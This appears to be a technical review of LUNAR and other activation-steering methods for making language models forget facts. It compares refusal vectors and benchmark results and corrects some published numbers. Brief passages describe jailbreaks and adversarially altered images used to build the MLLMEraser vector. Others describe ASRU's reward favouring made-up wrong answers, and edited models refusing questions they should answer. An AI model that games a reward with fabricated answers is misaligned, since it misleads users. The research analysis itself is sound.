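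The vector leads from one group to the other by arithmetic. If $\bar a_f$ and $\bar a_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the average activations on the forget and reference sets, the vector is $r = \bar a_{\mathrm{ref}} - \bar a_f$, and adding it moves the forget-set average to $\bar a_f + r = \bar a_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This holds for any two groups at any layer, even recipes and Latin poems. It makes using unrelated groups plausible, but it cannot show that either group has a meaningful feature or that the model's behaviour will change.

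Unlike a perfectly matched contrast, the unlearning vector can change the topic an activation represents as well as whether the model declines. For example, suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents the topic and the second represents whether the model declines. Contract questions average $(6, 0)$ and harmful requests average $(1, 4)$. The unlearning vector is $(-5, 4)$, so it moves the contract questions to $(1, 4)$, where they look like harmful requests that the model declines. A perfectly matched contrast would give the vector $(0, 4)$ and move the contract questions to $(6, 4)$, where they still look like contract questions but the model declines them.

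The matched vector seems better suited to unlearning, because it does not make a contract question look like a harmful request. But it may lead to a combination that the model has rarely or never produced, and later layers may not produce a refusal from it. The vector from unrelated groups leads to the average of states from which the model does refuse.

LUNAR can tolerate this unwanted change of topic better than ordinary steering, where the change could distort all the model's replies. LUNAR's choice of layer avoids refusals that cite danger, and its training largely confines the vector to the forget set.

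### Where individual questions land

An average in the right place does not guarantee that each question ends up there. Suppose, as a simplification, that later layers compute a refusal score $s(a) = w \cdot a$ for some fixed direction $w$, and that the model declines if the score is above a threshold. After the shift, a forget-set question with activation $a_i$ has the score

$$s(a_i + r) = s(\bar a_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \big(s(a_i) - s(\bar a_f)\big).$$

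If the threshold is 2 and the reference average scores 5, three questions that scored −1, 0 and 1 now score 4, 5 and 6, and the model declines them all. A more varied forget set with scores of −4, 0 and 4 has the same average, but its questions now score 1, 5 and 9, so the model still answers the first one.

The formula also explains why a difference in topic between the two sets does not harm the refusal itself. Only the part of $r$ along $w$ changes the score, and this part equals $s(\bar a_{\mathrm{ref}}) - s(\bar a_f)$. The vector therefore pushes towards refusal as long as the reference set scores higher on refusal than the forget set, however much the sets differ in other directions. In a real model the later layers are not linear, so a large change of topic could also affect the refusal.

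Whether individual questions end up in a refusal-like region depends on how wide that region is. Shen and colleagues suggest it is broad, while the activations for a particular fact occupy a precise location. This is their hypothesis for why an attack on LUNAR failed, and they do not measure the size of either region. If they are right, most questions about a single contract or author would end up in the refusal-like region, since these questions resemble one another.

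Averaging over varied prompts can also cancel out directions that conflict, as Turani and colleagues warn. If half of a forget set extends in direction $(3, 0)$ and the other half in direction $(-3, 0)$, the average is $(0, 0)$, which describes neither half. GUARD-IT therefore divides the forget set into clusters of similar texts and computes an average for each. The same concern applies to LUNAR's reference set, which covers harassment, fraud and other subjects. The average of several refusing states may lie between them, at a point where the model does not refuse.

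### A case in which redirection rarely produced refusal

Guang and colleagues' results cast doubt on the last step of the argument, that behaviour follows the average. Their method first redirects activations by training one down-projection, as LUNAR does. Their reference set pairs synthetic faces that the model was never trained on with questions about private information. The forget set contains similar questions about fictional people whom the model has learned to recognise. The two sets are therefore much better matched than LUNAR's, and differ mainly in whether the model can recognise the person.

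They add a multiplier $\lambda$ to the shift, which changes where the average lands:

$$\bar a_f + \lambda r = (1-\lambda)\,\bar a_f + \lambda\,\bar a_{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the target for the forget-set average is the reference average, as in LUNAR, and Qwen3-VL-4B refused in only 1% of sampled replies to forget-set questions. At $\lambda = 3$, which puts the target well beyond the reference average, the rate was 5%. The highest rate Guang and colleagues report in their search for the best layer is 8%.

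For the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, $\lambda$ was 0.2, so redirection aimed only a fifth of the way to the reference average. Redirection alone lowered ROUGE-L on the forget set from 0.600 to 0.577. To make refusals reliable, reinforcement learning was added, which samples several replies and rewards refusals of forget-set questions and correct answers to similar retained ones. This lowered the score to 0.398. Reinforcement learning without redirection lowered it only to 0.553, so the few refusals that redirection produced may have given the later training something to reward.

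One explanation is that the reference average represented guessing instead of refusal, since Guang and colleagues write that models of this kind typically do not refuse on their own.

Another possible explanation is that the activations never reached their targets. Guang and colleagues trained for three epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, which is 10 to 100 times lower than LUNAR's, and they shifted only the last token of each prompt. These differences prevent a direct comparison with LUNAR, but the experiment shows that well-matched groups and a correct formula are not enough to produce refusals.

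### What LUNAR's experiments establish

LUNAR succeeded with both of its reference sets. The forget set is the same in both cases, so the two unlearning vectors differ by

$$r_{\mathrm{harmful}} - r_{\mathrm{invented}} = \bar a_{\mathrm{harmful}} - \bar a_{\mathrm{invented}}.$$

This difference includes everything that distinguishes a request for help with fraud from a question about an imaginary sport. Yet both vectors removed the targeted facts from all five models and had nearly the same effect on retained knowledge. This is good evidence that the reference set's topic has little influence on forgetting.

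The experiments do not show that steering works without any contrast. The original model declines both reference sets and answers the forget set, so the groups always differ in the behaviour that LUNAR is meant to change. LUNAR resembles the method of Arditi and colleagues in this respect, with contract questions in place of harmless instructions. The main difference is that LUNAR's prompts are not chosen to be similar in other respects.

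Shen and colleagues conjecture more generally that the feature of any group of prompts can be mapped to that of any other. LUNAR's experiments do not test this, which would require destinations other than refusal. For instance, one could redirect activations on contract questions towards the average activation on requests for poems and see whether the model starts writing verse.

LUNAR also does not compare its unlearning vector with one computed from matched prompts on the same forget set. Its results show that matching is unnecessary for good scores on these benchmarks, but matched prompts might still give more reliable refusals or better reasons for them. Dang and colleagues used a better-matched refusal vector for unlearning, but on a different task and in different layers, so their results don't show whether matching would improve LUNAR's refusals.

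### Mean-centring, an earlier method without an opposite

Steering without an opposing group predates LUNAR. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) took the average activation on texts with a desired property and subtracted the average over general training text. They used the resulting vectors to steer models away from toxic language and to move a story towards a chosen genre. To steer towards fantasy, for example, this method needs a collection of fantasy stories but no matching collection of non-fantasy stories.

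The subtraction is necessary because a model's activations share a large component, which would otherwise dominate the average of any group. The mean-centred vector is $\bar a_{\mathrm{target}} - \mu$, where $\mu$ is the average activation over general text.

LUNAR's vector is the difference between two vectors of this kind:

$$\bar a_{\mathrm{ref}} - \bar a_f = (\bar a_{\mathrm{ref}} - \mu) - (\bar a_f - \mu).$$

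The difference between the reference and forget averages adds what distinguishes the reference set from general text and removes what distinguishes the forget set. Mean-centring on the reference set alone would do only the first. The average activation on the forget set would then differ from the reference average by $\bar a_f - \mu$, which could matter for unlearning because it characterises the forgotten subject.

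### How later methods choose their groups

Later methods have mostly returned to some form of matching. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMEraser*, which also works on models that process images, even build their vector without the forget set. The choices compare as follows:

| Method | Average that the vector leads to | Average that it leads away from |
|---|---|---|
| LUNAR | Harmful requests or invented questions | Forget-set questions |
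| Nullify | Forget-set questions followed by "I don't know" | The same questions followed by their answers |
| ASRU | Private questions about unseen faces | Forget-set questions about known faces |
| MLLMEraser | Harmful requests that the model refuses, with ordinary images | Harmful requests that it obeys, with altered images |
| GUARD-IT | Retain-set texts, up to a scale factor | Forget-set texts |

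#### Nullify: the same question with two endings

Nullify comes closest to matched pairs. Zhai and colleagues point out that forgotten and retained questions look alike on the surface and have no labels that mark a difference in behaviour. They therefore create the contrast themselves, by adding either the memorised answer or a fixed statement of ignorance to each forget-set question $q_i$. They record the activation at the last token of each version and subtract the averages:

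$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a(q_i, \text{answer}_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a(q_i, \text{“I don't know”}).$$

This vector points towards the answer, so Nullify applies it with a negative multiplier. The content of the questions should largely cancel. However, the last token ends a different factual answer each time on one side and always ends the same short statement on the other, so the vector also includes differences in length, wording and variety.

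Zhai and colleagues measure the activations after a complete reply but add the vector to the tokens of the question, before the reply has begun. A model that has just said "I don't know" may be in a different state from one that is about to say it.

Matching also does not ensure a suitable explanation. When asked whether the fictitious author Moshe Ben-David had received awards for Islamic literature, the steered model replied that this "is not provided in the given text", although the question did not refer to any text.

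Zhai and colleagues tested the contrastive direction by replacing it with a random vector of the same length. For ten forgotten TOFU authors, forget quality fell from 0.965 to 0.466, while general usefulness fell only from 0.622 to 0.600. They conclude that forgetting depends on the contrastive direction.

The evidence for this is weaker than the drop suggests. Even the random vector scored far above the passing mark of 0.05. Changing Nullify's other settings while keeping the contrastive direction had effects of similar size. Raising the penalty on large corrections from 10 to 50 also gave 0.466, and a different limit on which directions the correction may use gave 0.394. Zhai and colleagues chose their standard settings for the contrastive vector, which may have put the random one at a disadvantage.

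The test also compares a contrastive vector with noise, but not with a vector from an unrelated group of prompts that the model declines, so it does not settle LUNAR's claim. LUNAR had a lower forget quality than Nullify in the same study, but the two methods differ in much more than their directions.

#### MLLMEraser: refused and obeyed requests

Ding and colleagues compare harmful requests that the model refuses with harmful requests that it obeys. The obeyed requests include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past safety training. Since both groups are harmful, harmfulness should partly cancel, which it cannot do when researchers compare harmful with harmless instructions. The resulting vector may therefore be less likely to make the model treat an ordinary question as dangerous.

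They apply the same idea to images. They start with an ordinary image and repeatedly make small changes to its pixels that raise the probability of a harmful reply, keeping the total change within a fixed limit. The altered images accompany the jailbreaks, and the originals accompany the requests that the model refuses.

This vector is the average for refused requests, $\bar a^+$, minus the average for obeyed ones, $\bar a^-$. Neither comes from the forget set, so subtracting $\bar a^-$ does not cancel the forget-set average $\bar a_f$, and adding the full vector moves that average to $\bar a_f + \bar a^+ - \bar a^-$. The matched vector in the earlier example led to the same kind of state, in which the topic stays the same and only the behaviour changes. Ding and colleagues show that this can work. Their vector suppresses answers about fictional people, although it is computed entirely from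 harmful requests.

One of their experiments tests how much the choice of contrast matters. They computed a second vector from the texts alone, without the altered images, and compared the two on Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Measure on the forget set | Before unlearning | Text-only contrast | Text and image contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 67.2% | 48.4% | 19.2% |
| ROUGE-L of written answers | 0.642 | 0.483 | 0.165 |
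| Fill-in-the-blank accuracy | 36.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |

The image contrast made a large difference on multiple-choice questions and written answers but almost none on fill-in-the-blank questions. Ding and colleagues attribute the gain to how these models merge images and text into a joint representation, which a contrast between texts captures only partly. The gain may also come partly from a larger shift produced by contrasting both images and text. Comparing vectors of equal length would separate the two explanations.

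#### GUARD-IT: away from the forget set

GUARD-IT does not aim at refusal at all. Turani and colleagues take the average $p$ of the forget-set clusters that match a question and remove the part that points in the same direction as the retain-set average $\bar a_r$:

$$v = p - c\,\bar a_r, \qquad c = \frac{p\cdot \bar a_r}{\lVert \bar a_r\rVert^2}.$$

They then steer against $v$. An ordinary difference of means would be $p - \bar a_r$, so the two vectors differ only by a multiple of the retain-set average. If $\bar a_r = (10, 0)$ and $p = (11, 2)$, then $c = 1.1$ and $v = (0, 2)$, while the difference of means is $(1, 2)$. The projection also removes the small amount by which the forget-set average extends further in the shared direction. When the two averages have a similar length and direction, as they should for questions about similar authors, $c$ is close to 1 and the choice makes little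 difference to the vector.

Subtracting the difference of means would put $p$ exactly on the retain-set average, by the same arithmetic that puts LUNAR's forget-set average on the reference average. Subtracting $v$ puts it at $c\,\bar a_r$, a multiple of the retain-set average. GUARD-IT's activations do not land exactly there because it changes the length of the vector and the strength of the shift. But the shift is still towards activations typical of questions about retained authors, which the model answers. A confident guess would therefore be a natural result, and it would fit the retraining standard better than the ignorance standard.

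#### FALCON: contrast in the training loss

*FALCON* (2025) uses "contrastive" in another sense. It trains the model with a contrastive loss, which pulls some activations closer together and pushes others apart. LUNAR's training also separates two sets of activations, but by giving every token a fixed target. A method can use either a contrastive loss or matched prompts without the other, so FALCON's results are not evidence about whether LUNAR needs a better-matched reference set.

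### The contrast that unlearning would ideally use

Ding and colleagues observe that the ideal comparison for unlearning is between a model that has forgotten the information and one that still has it. Both models would receive the same questions, so topic, wording and length would be identical, and only the knowledge would differ. With $a_{\mathrm{retrained}}$ and $a_{\mathrm{original}}$ for the activations of the two models, the vector would be

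$$r_{\mathrm{ideal}} = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x\in D_f}\big(a_{\mathrm{retrained}}(x) - a_{\mathrm{original}}(x)\big).$$

They reject this as a practical method because it requires the retrained model that unlearning is meant to avoid. But researchers already train such a model for evaluation on TOFU and PISTOL, so they could compute this vector and compare it with those of LUNAR and Nullify, using the same layer, length and training procedure for all three. The retrained model on PISTOL tends to guess, so its vector would probably lead to guesses too. For the ignorance standard, a better comparison would be the same question with and without an instruction to admit ignorance, if the model follows the instruction.

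## Fluency, retained knowledge and downstream behaviour

Shen and colleagues compare how seven edited versions of Llama 2 7B reply to the earlier question about when the contract between Wnzatj SAS and Jzrcws SA took effect (06-02-1998).

| Method | Reply |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 06-03-2007 |
| Gradient difference | 06-03-2007 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 06-02-1998 |
| DPO | "I'm not sure what you're asking." |
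| NPO | 05-09-2019 |
| RMU | A number, then strings of quotation marks |
| LUNAR | Cannot determine the date; names both companies |

Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The KL variant instead penalises drift from the original model's predictions on the retain set. Here the KL variant failed to remove the date. The DPO model declined to answer, but it treated a clear question as unclear.

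The replies on TOFU follow the same pattern. The fictitious author Jaime Vasquez writes true crime. After gradient ascent, the model described books of interviews about the collapse of the Chicago Tribune, and after NPO it described interviews about the Holocaust. The KL variant still gave the right genre. The DPO model replied, "They can't... they just can't write about that stuff." Only LUNAR's model apologised in a normal sentence and named the author. These examples are hand-picked, so comparing the methods requires scores over whole test sets.

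### Results on PISTOL and TOFU

The next table compares LUNAR with whichever competing method had the best Deviation Score, which is the combined error on forgetting and retention. Each experiment removed one contract or one author.

| Model | LUNAR: forget / retain ROUGE-1 | LUNAR: Deviation Score | Best competitor: forget / retain ROUGE-1 | Best competitor: Deviation Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
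| **PISTOL** | | | | |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.007 / 0.922 | 7.8 | DPO: 0.200 / 0.890 | 22.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.063 / 1.000 | 6.3 | DPO: 0.093 / 0.785 | 23.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.017 / 0.943 | 5.9 | DPO: 0.242 / 0.957 | 24.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.027 / 0.926 | 7.8 | DPO: 0.200 / 0.825 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.147 / 0.955 | 15.3 | NPO: 0.250 / 0.853 | 29.1 |
| **TOFU** | | | | |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.109 / 0.898 | 14.9 | DPO: 0.080 / 0.871 | 15.2 |
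| Gemma 7B | 0.127 / 0.967 | 13.1 | DPO: 0.186 / 0.921 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.137 / 0.958 | 14.3 | Gradient difference: 0.229 / 0.896 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.119 / 0.825 | 21.1 | DPO: 0.193 / 0.763 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.109 / about 0.93 | 13.2 | DPO: 0.067 / about 0.79 | 21.7 |

Some of the published numbers are wrong. For Qwen2.5 on TOFU, the retain scores of five methods are identical to their scores on PISTOL and do not match the Deviation Scores, so someone probably copied them from the wrong column. The two approximate values in the table are inferred from the Deviation Scores. For DPO with Llama 3 on PISTOL, the two ROUGE-1 scores give a Deviation Score of 26.6, not the published 21.6. Neither error changes which method comes first.

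Shen and colleagues claim that LUNAR improves the Deviation Score by a factor of 2.9 to 11.7. This is true on PISTOL with the three older models, Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2, but the low end of the range compares LUNAR with the best competitor on Llama 2, and the high end with the worst competitor on Gemma. Against the best competitor alone, the improvement on these three models is a factor of 2.9 to about 4.2.

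The claim does not hold for the other results. On PISTOL with Qwen2.5, NPO's error is only 1.9 times LUNAR's. On TOFU, the best competitor's error is at most 1.8 times LUNAR's, and with Llama 2 the two are nearly tied at 15.2 and 14.9. The paper gives one value per setting and no margin of error, so a difference of 0.3 could easily be due to chance.

On TOFU with Gemma, most of LUNAR's error comes from the forget set, where refusals can repeat words from the answer. With Llama 3, the larger problem is retention, as the model lost about a sixth of its score on the retained authors after forgetting one of 200. Retention was almost the same with NPO (0.824).

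The near-tie on Llama 2 also shows that the Deviation Score barely measures fluency. The DPO reply about Jaime Vasquez comes from the same experiment, and it counts as a success because it shares almost no words with the correct answer.

### The control score

Shen and colleagues judge the quality of the replies by the control score, which measures how similar the replies are to a list of statements of inability to answer. LUNAR has the highest score in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. On PISTOL it scores between 0.640 and 0.701, while the retrained models score between 0.352 and 0.362. Its lead over DPO on PISTOL is large for Qwen2.5 (0.649 against 0.417) but negligible for Gemma (0.701 against 0.692).

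LUNAR selects its layer using nearly the same measure, so a fairer test would use either human judges or statements that were not used to select the layer.

The score also does not distinguish fluent text from gibberish. On PISTOL with Llama 2, RMU scores 0.351 and the retrained model 0.355, although RMU's sample reply is a string of quotation marks and the retrained model answers every retained question correctly. A value near 0.35 therefore means only that a reply doesn't resemble an apology. In a later experiment, gradient ascent ruined Gemma, leaving it with a ROUGE-1 of 0.000 on the forget set and 0.017 on the retain set. It still scored 0.404 on what appears to be the same measure of resemblance to an apology, above the retrained model's 0.356.

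The control score also cannot support the claim that LUNAR's replies vary with the question. A model that answered every question with the same sentence from the list would score very well. A reply that names the contract may even score lower, because it adds words that no sentence on the list contains. The evidence for varied replies is the handful of published examples.

### General tests before and after

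To check for wider damage, Shen and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on five multiple-choice tests, mostly of science and everyday physical reasoning:

| Test | Before | After LUNAR |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.717 | 0.724 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.462 | 0.470 |
| PIQA | 0.773 | 0.763 |
| SciQ | 0.898 | 0.903 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.438 | 0.432 |

Three scores rose and two fell, all slightly, and the average stayed at 0.658. This is unsurprising, since a detector trained on contracts or authors should respond weakly to questions about physics.

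The test is nevertheless narrow, since it covers only one model and the paper does not state what that model had forgotten. All the paper's forget sets are small, with at most 20 questions per deletion request. Multiple-choice tests can also miss refusals, as happened in Dang and colleagues' experiment with a refusal vector. The five scores are good evidence that LUNAR leaves general knowledge in place after a small deletion, but they cannot show whether the model still answers ordinary questions in writing.

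### A second deletion request

Deletion requests arrive over time, so a developer will often have to edit a model that has already unlearned something. Shen and colleagues tested this on PISTOL by removing the contract between companies A and C from models that had already unlearned the one between A and B. The Deviation Scores after the second request can be calculated from the published ROUGE-1 scores.

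| Model | Retain ROUGE-1 after first request | Retain ROUGE-1 after second request | Deviation Score after first request | Deviation Score after second request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.922 | 0.848 | 7.8 | 15.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.000 | 0.823 | 6.3 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.943 | 0.777 | 5.9 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.926 | 0.850 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.955 | 0.971 | 15.3 | 5.4 |

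Forgetting remains comparable to that after one request, with the forget score below 0.1 on all five models. Retention is worse on four of them, although Shen and colleagues describe the results as comparable. The retention error doubled on both Llama models, more than tripled on Gemma and almost quadrupled on Qwen2, but fell on Qwen2.5.

The other methods did much worse than LUNAR, which had the lowest combined error on every model. On Llama 2, the retain score fell to 0.145 with gradient ascent, 0.419 with NPO and 0.565 with DPO. Gradient difference kept it at 0.850, but the forget score was 0.495. On Gemma, DPO had a retain score of 0.947 but a forget score of 0.586.

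The form of the edit suggests why the damage adds up. If both edits use the same layer, the final matrix is approximately

$$W_0 + u_1 r_1^\top + u_2 r_2^\top,$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two detectors and $r_1$ and $r_2$ the two unlearning vectors. A retained question that partly triggers both detectors receives two pushes, both towards refusal. Each push might be too weak to change the reply by itself. With more requests, more retained questions could cross the threshold, but two requests are too few to tell how fast this would happen.

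The paper also does not specify whether the forget score after the second request covers both contracts or only the newer one. If it covers only the newer one, the experiment cannot show whether the first contract stayed forgotten.

### Other researchers' runs of LUNAR

Two later teams compared LUNAR with their own methods, using larger forget sets and other models. Both had an interest in LUNAR performing worse than their own method. LUNAR's first author, William Shen, also belongs to one of the teams, Kim and colleagues. This makes their comparison less independent, but it also makes them less likely to have applied LUNAR incorrectly.

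#### Retention on PISTOL and TOFU

Kim and colleagues measure retention as the average ROUGE-L across retained items, questions about real authors and questions about general world facts. In their PISTOL test, which removed the contract between A and C, LUNAR scored 0.87 on Llama 2 7B and 0.92 on Qwen2.5 7B, the best of six methods on both models. Shen and colleagues report slightly higher retain scores of 0.922 and 0.955, but these cover only retained contracts and follow a different deletion. Both sets of results therefore indicate that LUNAR retains knowledge well on PISTOL.

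On TOFU, the picture is less favourable. These are the average ROUGE-L scores for LUNAR, with those of Kim and colleagues' method, TULIP, in brackets:

| Model | 2 authors forgotten | 10 authors forgotten | 20 authors forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 (0.95) | 0.84 (0.94) | 0.87 (0.94) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.79 (0.88) | 0.71 (0.80) | 0.76 (0.88) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.63 (0.81) | 0.68 (0.88) | 0.55 (0.81) |

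With ten authors forgotten, the retrained 8B model scored 0.94, and LUNAR scored about 10% lower. RMU matched the retrained model's score, although it forgot less. LUNAR fell furthest behind TULIP on the smallest model. LUNAR's developers didn't test it on models with fewer than seven billion parameters, so these results are the main evidence on smaller models.

Forgetting also varied from run to run. For ten authors on the 8B model, LUNAR's forget quality averaged 0.54 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so some runs probably matched the retrained model closely while others nearly failed the test. Shen and colleagues report only single values, which do not show this variation.

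Kim and colleagues also print three sample replies from LUNAR on the 8B model. The reply to a question about the name of a geology author from Karachi was that it "is not provided", a reasonable refusal. The reply about an author born in Tokyo was "Takashi", which is part of the correct answer, Takashi Nakamura. The reply about an author from Cape Town gave the full name as "Author1". These replies show that redirection does not always end in a fluent refusal, but they cannot establish a rate, because there are only three and competitors chose them.

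#### Damage beyond the fictitious authors

Zhai and colleagues report larger losses with Llama 2 7B. They list results for the retained fictitious authors separately from those for real authors and general facts. They took the NPO figures from earlier work with the same setup.

| ROUGE-L on | Before unlearning | LUNAR, 10 authors | LUNAR, 20 authors | NPO, 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained fictitious authors | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
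| Real authors | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| World facts | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

NPO mainly harmed performance on questions about the other fictitious authors and hardly affected performance on the real ones. LUNAR's damage spread further and followed the order of similarity to the forget set, being largest for the fictitious authors, smaller for the real authors and smallest for world facts. One would expect this pattern from a detector that has learned to respond partly to questions about authors in general.

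The size of the forget set may explain why Shen and colleagues saw much less damage (0.898 on the retained authors) when the same model forgot one author. With one author, the detector has more trainable parameters (11,008) than training tokens and can fit nearly all the tokens. With 20 authors, there are about 40,000 tokens, assuming 50 per question-answer pair. The detector can no longer fit them all, so it gives some retained tokens a substantial share of the shift.

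Differences in how the two groups ran LUNAR may also matter. Zhai and colleagues trained a LoRA correction with about 66,000 parameters, just over half the number in a rank-8 correction to this model's down-projection, so they may have used a lower rank or changed a different matrix. They also describe LUNAR as leaving the base model's weights unmodified, which does not match the original method.

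The usual summary score for TOFU shows little of this damage. It is the harmonic mean of nine values, which are ROUGE-L, the probability of the right answer and the truth ratio, each measured on three kinds of question. When LUNAR was used to forget 20 authors, the summary score fell only from 0.62 to 0.55, while the average of the three ROUGE-L scores fell from 0.94 to 0.62.

Kim and colleagues reject the summary score because unlearning can raise its probability terms even when the written answers get worse. They cite a model whose score rose from 0.627 to 0.690 after unlearning. Zhai and colleagues' results include an example of the same effect: on questions about real authors, LUNAR's ROUGE-L fell from 0.93 to 0.60, while its score for the probability of the right answer rose from 0.44 to 0.52. One explanation is that the edited model declined or evaded questions to which it still had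 the answer.

#### Broader subjects

On news articles from MUSE, Zhai and colleagues found that LUNAR barely lowered the score for retained knowledge, from 0.54 to 0.52. But it also removed little of the knowledge it was meant to remove. The score for knowledge of the forgotten articles fell from 0.63 to 0.55, while the retrained model scored 0.33.

Kim and colleagues tested LUNAR on hazardous knowledge with Zephyr 7B. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 64.7% to 55.3%, the smallest reduction of the six methods, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 58.9% to 52.7%. For cybersecurity, WMDP accuracy fell by only 1.9 points and MMLU accuracy by 1.3. The test suits LUNAR badly because the training material consists of raw documents, which "I cannot answer" does not naturally continue, and because the model answers by choosing among four options. Zephyr also responded weakly to a refusal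 vector in Dang and colleagues' experiments. Still, the biology result shows that LUNAR can damage general knowledge when the forget set is a whole field.

### Retained questions that the model refuses

An edited model that refuses questions about forgotten contracts may also refuse questions about similar contracts that it should still know. The linear detector makes this likely, since a question halfway between the two sets receives half the shift. Retain scores show that some answers have got worse, but they can't distinguish refusals from wrong answers because ROUGE gives both a low score.

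The retain scores do give a lower limit on the number of damaged answers. If the score averages over all 380 retained questions in PISTOL, one completely ruined answer lowers it by 1/380. Llama 2's retain score of 0.922 then means that at least 30 answers got worse, assuming all were correct before. After the second deletion request, with 360 questions left, the minimum is 64 for Gemma and 81 for Qwen2.

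Shen and colleagues do not report how many of these answers were refusals, or which contracts they were about. Contracts that share a company with the forgotten one would be the most informative. Kim and colleagues identify these as the main difficulty of PISTOL, because the model has to forget a contract and still know the companies that signed it. A direct test would count refusals on these contracts separately.

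### Reinforcement learning after redirection

Guang and colleagues address wrongful refusals of questions close to the forgotten data during training. Their method, ASRU, applies LUNAR's redirection step and then reinforcement learning. They say they added the second stage because the redirected model cannot distinguish forgotten from retained questions finely enough and refuses some retained questions unnecessarily.

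They give no rate for these unnecessary refusals. Redirection alone rarely produced refusals even on the forget set, so the extra stage seems to have been needed mainly to make the model refuse at all.

#### The reward

The second stage uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores sampled replies by fixed rules and makes those above the average more likely. Each attempt covers a pair of questions, one from the forget set and one from a boundary set of retained questions that closely resemble it. The boundary set contains 27.3% of the retain set. The rules, applied from top to bottom, are:

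| Reply to a forgotten question | Reward | Reply to a boundary question | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the true answer | 0 | Matches the true answer | 1 |
| Refuses | 1 | Refuses | 0 |
| ROUGE-L above 0 and below 0.4 | 0.5 | ROUGE-L above 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Anything else | 0.1 | Anything else | 0.1 |

The total reward for an attempt is the sum of the two. Suppose the model makes three attempts. In the first, it refuses the forgotten question and answers its neighbour, which earns 2. In the second it refuses both, and in the third it answers both. Each of these earns 1, so refusing everything scores no better than refusing nothing. The average is about 1.33, so training strengthens the first attempt by 0.67 and weakens each of the others by 0.33.

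Redirection comes first so that GRPO has some refusals to reward. If 1% of replies to forgotten questions are refusals, a group of eight replies has about an 8% chance of containing at least one refusal, and this rises to 34% if 5% are refusals.

The reward can also favour dishonest answers. A made-up answer that shares a few words with the true one receives 0.5, so a model that rarely refuses can increase its reward by making up wrong answers. The reward's rules recognise refusals by fixed patterns and do not check whether the stated reason is true.

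#### The effect on retention and replies

Guang and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn on Qwen3-VL-8B, with 5% of the fictional people to be forgotten. The first three columns of the table are ROUGE-L scores. The last column is the average of two ratings from 0 to 5 that GPT-4o-mini gave to replies to questions about those people, one for how well the replies refuse in context and one for how little they leak.

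| Version | Forget set | Retain set | Real celebrities | Quality of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.600 | 0.570 | 0.430 | – |
| Redirection only | 0.577 | 0.556 | 0.430 | 0.38 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.553 | 0.546 | 0.409 | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.398 | 0.540 | 0.398 | 3.01 |
| Both, without the boundary set | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.275 | 4.18 |

The two stages together also improve the replies far more than either alone, with a modest loss of retained knowledge. Without the boundary set, the model scored as low on retained people as on forgotten ones. Its replies still received the best rating, because the judge saw only replies to questions about forgotten people and could not penalise refusals elsewhere. A measure of refusal quality is therefore misleading without a test on neighbouring questions.

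The boundary questions have to be close neighbours of the forgotten data. The retain score fell to 0.50 when Guang and colleagues replaced half of them with unrelated samples, and to 0.30 when they replaced all of them. LUNAR draws its retained items at random. In PISTOL and TOFU even a random item has the same form as the forgotten ones, but in a large and varied retain set most random items would be nothing like the forgotten data and would protect its neighbours poorly.

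ASRU's replies were much better than those of the five competing methods, none of which scored above 1 on any of the three models tested. LUNAR was not among them, so the closest comparison is the version with redirection only. The rating scale also favours ASRU, because it gives a wrong guess only 1 or 2 points for contextual refusal and the competing methods do not train the model to refuse.

Judges disagreed about how good the refusals were. For contextual refusal, GPT-4o-mini gave ASRU on the 8B model an average score of 2.98, GPT-5.1 gave it 2.07 and Claude 4.5 gave it 1.30. Three human annotators gave samples of its replies an average of 2.33. All three language models ranked ASRU first. But a generic refusal should earn 3 or 4 points on this scale, so an average between 1 and 3 means many replies were wrong guesses or revealed the answer.

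## Training the shift into the weights or applying it at run time

A steering vector added to every input also affects questions the model should still answer. When Turani and colleagues steered Llama 3.2 1B away from the forgotten TOFU authors by adding one vector to all inputs, the model's general usefulness fell from 0.60 to 0.00, and much of what it wrote about those authors was gibberish. The 3B model's usefulness fell less, from about 0.67 to 0.53. Dang and colleagues had the same problem when they added a truth vector to every prompt.

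Unlearning therefore needs a rule for when to steer. In LUNAR, the retrained down-projection supplies this rule, but methods that leave the weights unchanged need a separate one. GUARD-IT uses a gate that is either on or off. Nullify and MLLMEraser compute a score from the model's activations, after filtering out the directions typical of retained questions.

A program that runs alongside the model can read the whole question first and then steer all of the question's tokens. It can therefore use information from later in the question, which LUNAR's matrix lacks when it processes the opening words.

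### GUARD-IT: a gate outside the model

GUARD-IT needs one round of preparation, in which a small text encoder with 22 million parameters converts each forget-set text into a vector and a clustering algorithm groups texts with similar vectors. For each cluster, GUARD-IT stores the centre of its vectors and the language model's average activation at one layer. It also stores the average activation on the retain set.

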